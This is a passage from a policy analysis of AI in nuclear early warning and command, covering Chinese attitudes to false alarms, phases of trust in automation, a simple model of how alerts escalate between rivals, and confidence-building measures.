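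Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI will make a disarming strike practical, because an attacker would have to find all the launchers and hit them before they moved. But they point out that a state may react to a danger it believes in even if the danger isn't real. That makes the claim about insecure states more realistic but harder to disprove, since an outsider can nearly always find some sign of anxiety in a nuclear-armed state.

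### The fear of missing an attack

Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical writings as part of a study of AI in China's nuclear posture. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the Chinese authors were mainly concerned with false negatives, unlike American military analysts. In an EastWest Institute interview, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (2018), Saalman described the fear that a rival's new weapon might catch China off guard and leave it unable to respond in time. A state with this fear would be tempted by the last row of the sensor table.

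But Saalman said that Chinese planners recognise the danger of false positives, particularly if someone feeds false information into their systems. She gave this as one reason for China's interest in quantum encryption. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automatic retaliation. Saalman described the uses of AI in the 904 writings as relatively conservative.

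Richter and Tom examined how China might currently guard against false alarms. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require each to confirm the other, a practice called dual phenomenology. But Chinese researchers often propose combining the readings into a single assessment, which can make it hard for an officer to tell which sensor detected what. Some hope that AI will identify false alarms without slowing the response. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm rule requiring dual phenomenology and is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system.

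They acknowledge that outsiders cannot be very confident about this, because much of their evidence comes from engineering journals, and engineers would write about technical solutions whatever rules the officers in a warning centre follow. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) warns that Chinese secrecy has already led some American officials to assume the worst, for instance that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

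The evidence from the three countries supports a weaker claim than the original. Fear of a first strike makes states want faster and more sensitive warning systems. It has not clearly led any of the three to let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, although the doubts about Perimeter remain.

### How trust changes over time

Horowitz argues that the danger also depends on how long people have used a technology. He thinks hype and automation bias are most likely at first, and a trust gap later. His example of a trust gap is the leading Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well. With enough experience, people reach the last stage, calibration.

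On this account, the worst time is when enthusiasm is strong enough to get a system fielded but serious faults remain. Later, during the trust gap, officers might ignore a program that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz allows that a little excess distrust might help protect against automation bias in missile warning. He also thinks education can help people avoid trusting a system too much or too little. He cites his research with Lauren Kahn, in which people with little knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to trust it too much.

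Patriot went through something like this sequence, from confidence after 1991 to tight restrictions in 2003 and then better training. But not every technology does, and Horowitz describes his curve as notional. He mentions DVD players, whose performance and reputation rose together.

Calibration also requires finding out whether the machine was right, so a program that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way might never reach the last stage. Horowitz and colleagues warn that good peacetime performance could still lull leaders into trusting such a system in a crisis.

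### When each side reacts to the other

Even a state that handles its own false alarm well may alarm its rival. Suppose a false alarm leads country A to raise its alert by one unit. Country B then raises its own alert by *l* times A's last increase, A responds with *k* times B's last increase, and so on. Each full exchange multiplies the increases by *k* × *l*. If this product is below 1, the increases die out, and if it is above 1, they grow. The gain of a gun's controller similarly affects whether a disturbance dies out or grows, but an engineer can adjust that gain, while no one controls how both countries respond.

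| Exchange | A adds (both react at 0.8) | B adds (both react at 0.8) | A adds (both react at 1.2) | B adds (both react at 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.07 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 2.99 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 4.30 | 5.16 |

When both countries react at 0.8, the product is 0.64, and A's alert rises by less than 2.8 units in total. At 1.2, the product is 1.44, and A's alert has risen by nearly 12 units by the fifth exchange.

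A calm country can offset a nervous one. Suppose A answers each of B's increases with one 1.2 times as large, and B answers each of A's with one 0.8 times as large. The product is 0.96, and because this is below 1, the increases eventually die out. But they shrink so slowly that if A starts with an increase of one unit, it adds 25 units in total, and a war might start before the increases end.

A pause slows the growth without stopping it. When both countries react at 1.2, the increases become ten times as large after a little more than six exchanges, which takes about an hour if each exchange takes ten minutes. If the two governments agree to wait so that each exchange takes an hour, it takes more than six hours, but the increases still grow by 44 per cent with each exchange. If A instead halves its reaction from 1.2 to 0.6, the product of the two reactions falls to 0.72 and the increases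 start to shrink.

Automation can shorten each exchange. It can also fix a country's reaction in advance. If a rule makes the country respond to every alert with an equal one, its reaction is always 1, whatever the evidence. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that acting at machine speed might benefit a state if only that state did so, but harm both if its rival did too.

A third nuclear power makes this feedback less stable. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each respond with an increase equal to 0.6 times the combined increases of the other two. If only two of them were involved, the increases would shrink at every step. With all three, each has two rivals to react to, and the increases eventually grow by a fifth at every step.

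### Real alerts and a market crash

The best-known nuclear alerts look more like the stable case. In each, at least one side reacted weakly because people decided to hold back. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American bombers went to their highest alert of the Cold War, while Soviet long-range forces appear to have done much less. In October 1973, the United States raised the alert of its forces worldwide to deter Moscow from sending troops to the Middle East, and Soviet leaders chose not to alert their own forces in response. In November 1983, an American officer, Perroots, advised against matching a Soviet alert.

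Trading programs are an example of the opposite. On 6 May 2010 automated selling helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. An exchange then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The pause in trading worked because some sellers held back and buyers returned, so it doesn't show that a pause alone would stop a nuclear escalation. A rising nuclear alert doesn't attract people with an interest in reversing it, the way a falling price attracts bargain hunters. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which is impossible with a missile strike.

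The model of alerts leaves out a great deal. No government measures its alerts in units or reacts in a fixed proportion, and leaders may discover that an alarm was false and stand their forces down. They may also ignore small alerts and match large ones, in which case many harmless small alerts would be weak evidence of what a large one would do. The historical record also cannot include an alert that ended in an all-out nuclear war, because no one would be around to study it.

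### What caution has prevented and what it has cost

The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not prove that slow adoption was wise. Missile-warning systems have operated for about 66 years without such a war. If accidental wars happen at random, that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an average rate above about one war every 22 years. A much lower rate would still be intolerable, and the record cannot show whether caution or luck prevented a war.

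If the United States had set its missiles to launch automatically on NORAD's warnings in 1979, test data that looked like a Soviet attack could have started a war. Caution about automatic launching therefore almost certainly reduced the danger. Soviet satellites falsely reported an American missile attack in 1983, which suggests that adopting automated warning more slowly would also have helped.

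Slow adoption also left avoidable faults in place. When a chip corrupted NORAD's messages in 1980, the cyclic redundancy check was nearly 20 years old, but NORAD added one to those messages only after the false alarms. It would also have been simple to program a computer to compare outgoing messages with the original data. Neither measure required a machine to judge an enemy's intentions, and together they could have stopped the false missile counts before they reached other command posts.

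So caution seems to have prevented some accidents and allowed others. The mistake was delaying simple equipment checks, which engineers could have tested and which could not have launched anything.

### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can also try to reduce the danger together through confidence-building measures, which make an unintended war less likely and are usually less formal than arms-control treaties. Horowitz lists information sharing, inspections, rules for military operations, and limits on readiness.

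Advance notice of a launch can prevent the false alarm that starts an exchange of alerts. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. But a notice has to reach the people who watch the screens. In January 1995, Norway had told Russia about a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crew, and Russia reportedly activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase in response to the launch. Fixed rules would be well suited to automatically checking new detections against a list of announced launches.

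A hotline, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, lets leaders explain an alarm after it happens. In the model, a call only causes a pause unless it persuades the other side to react less strongly. That may be difficult if software caused the alarm because, as Horowitz notes, it is hard to show a rival that a software accident was an accident. Partly for this reason, he proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. He thinks the naval agreement on which he bases it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and he expects the new one to work best in peacetime.

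Limits on readiness directly reduce how strongly each side reacts to the other. Two states could agree, for example, not to send bombers into the air in response to each other's exercises. Such an agreement would do more than a hotline to stop each side from raising its alert level in response to the other, but a government that fears a surprise attack would find it hardest to accept.

A promise of human control rules out a purely automatic nuclear launch, but it does not weaken the reaction if officers follow a rule to match every alert. Shanahan adds that the agreement between Biden and Xi draws attention away from the less understood danger that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. China's commitment has become vaguer. Saalman notes that a Chinese government paper of November 2025 called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without specifying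 nuclear ones. China has also stayed out of the 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 countries supported, and the 2024 one, which 63 supported.

Such agreements are also harder to reach if insecure states do take bigger risks. Horowitz points out that the states most worried about their second strike may be the least willing to give up automatic launch systems. Lin (2025) stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that limits on software are also hard to verify. Sharing information about software could also help a rival improve its weapons. Horowitz suggests sharing only technology that makes weapons safer without making them more capable, like the electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. He admits that nobody yet knows how this would work for AI.

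In the model, one country can stop the growth by itself, without an agreement, if it reacts weakly enough. But an enemy might feign calm to catch that country's forces unprepared. A state with missiles safely at sea can take that risk more easily than one whose missiles are all on land, so making a rival's forces less secure may also make the rival's reactions more dangerous.

An essay in the companion volume to Boulanin's collection draws a similar conclusion about China and the United States. It recommends that they exchange information about AI in strategic weapons and accept that each is vulnerable to the other. It also suggests that the weaker side use AI to hide its mobile missiles, which could strengthen its confidence in retaliation without speeding up any launch. According to Saalman, the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review tacitly acknowledged mutual vulnerability with China, but some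 in China still suspected that Washington wanted absolute security at their country's expense.
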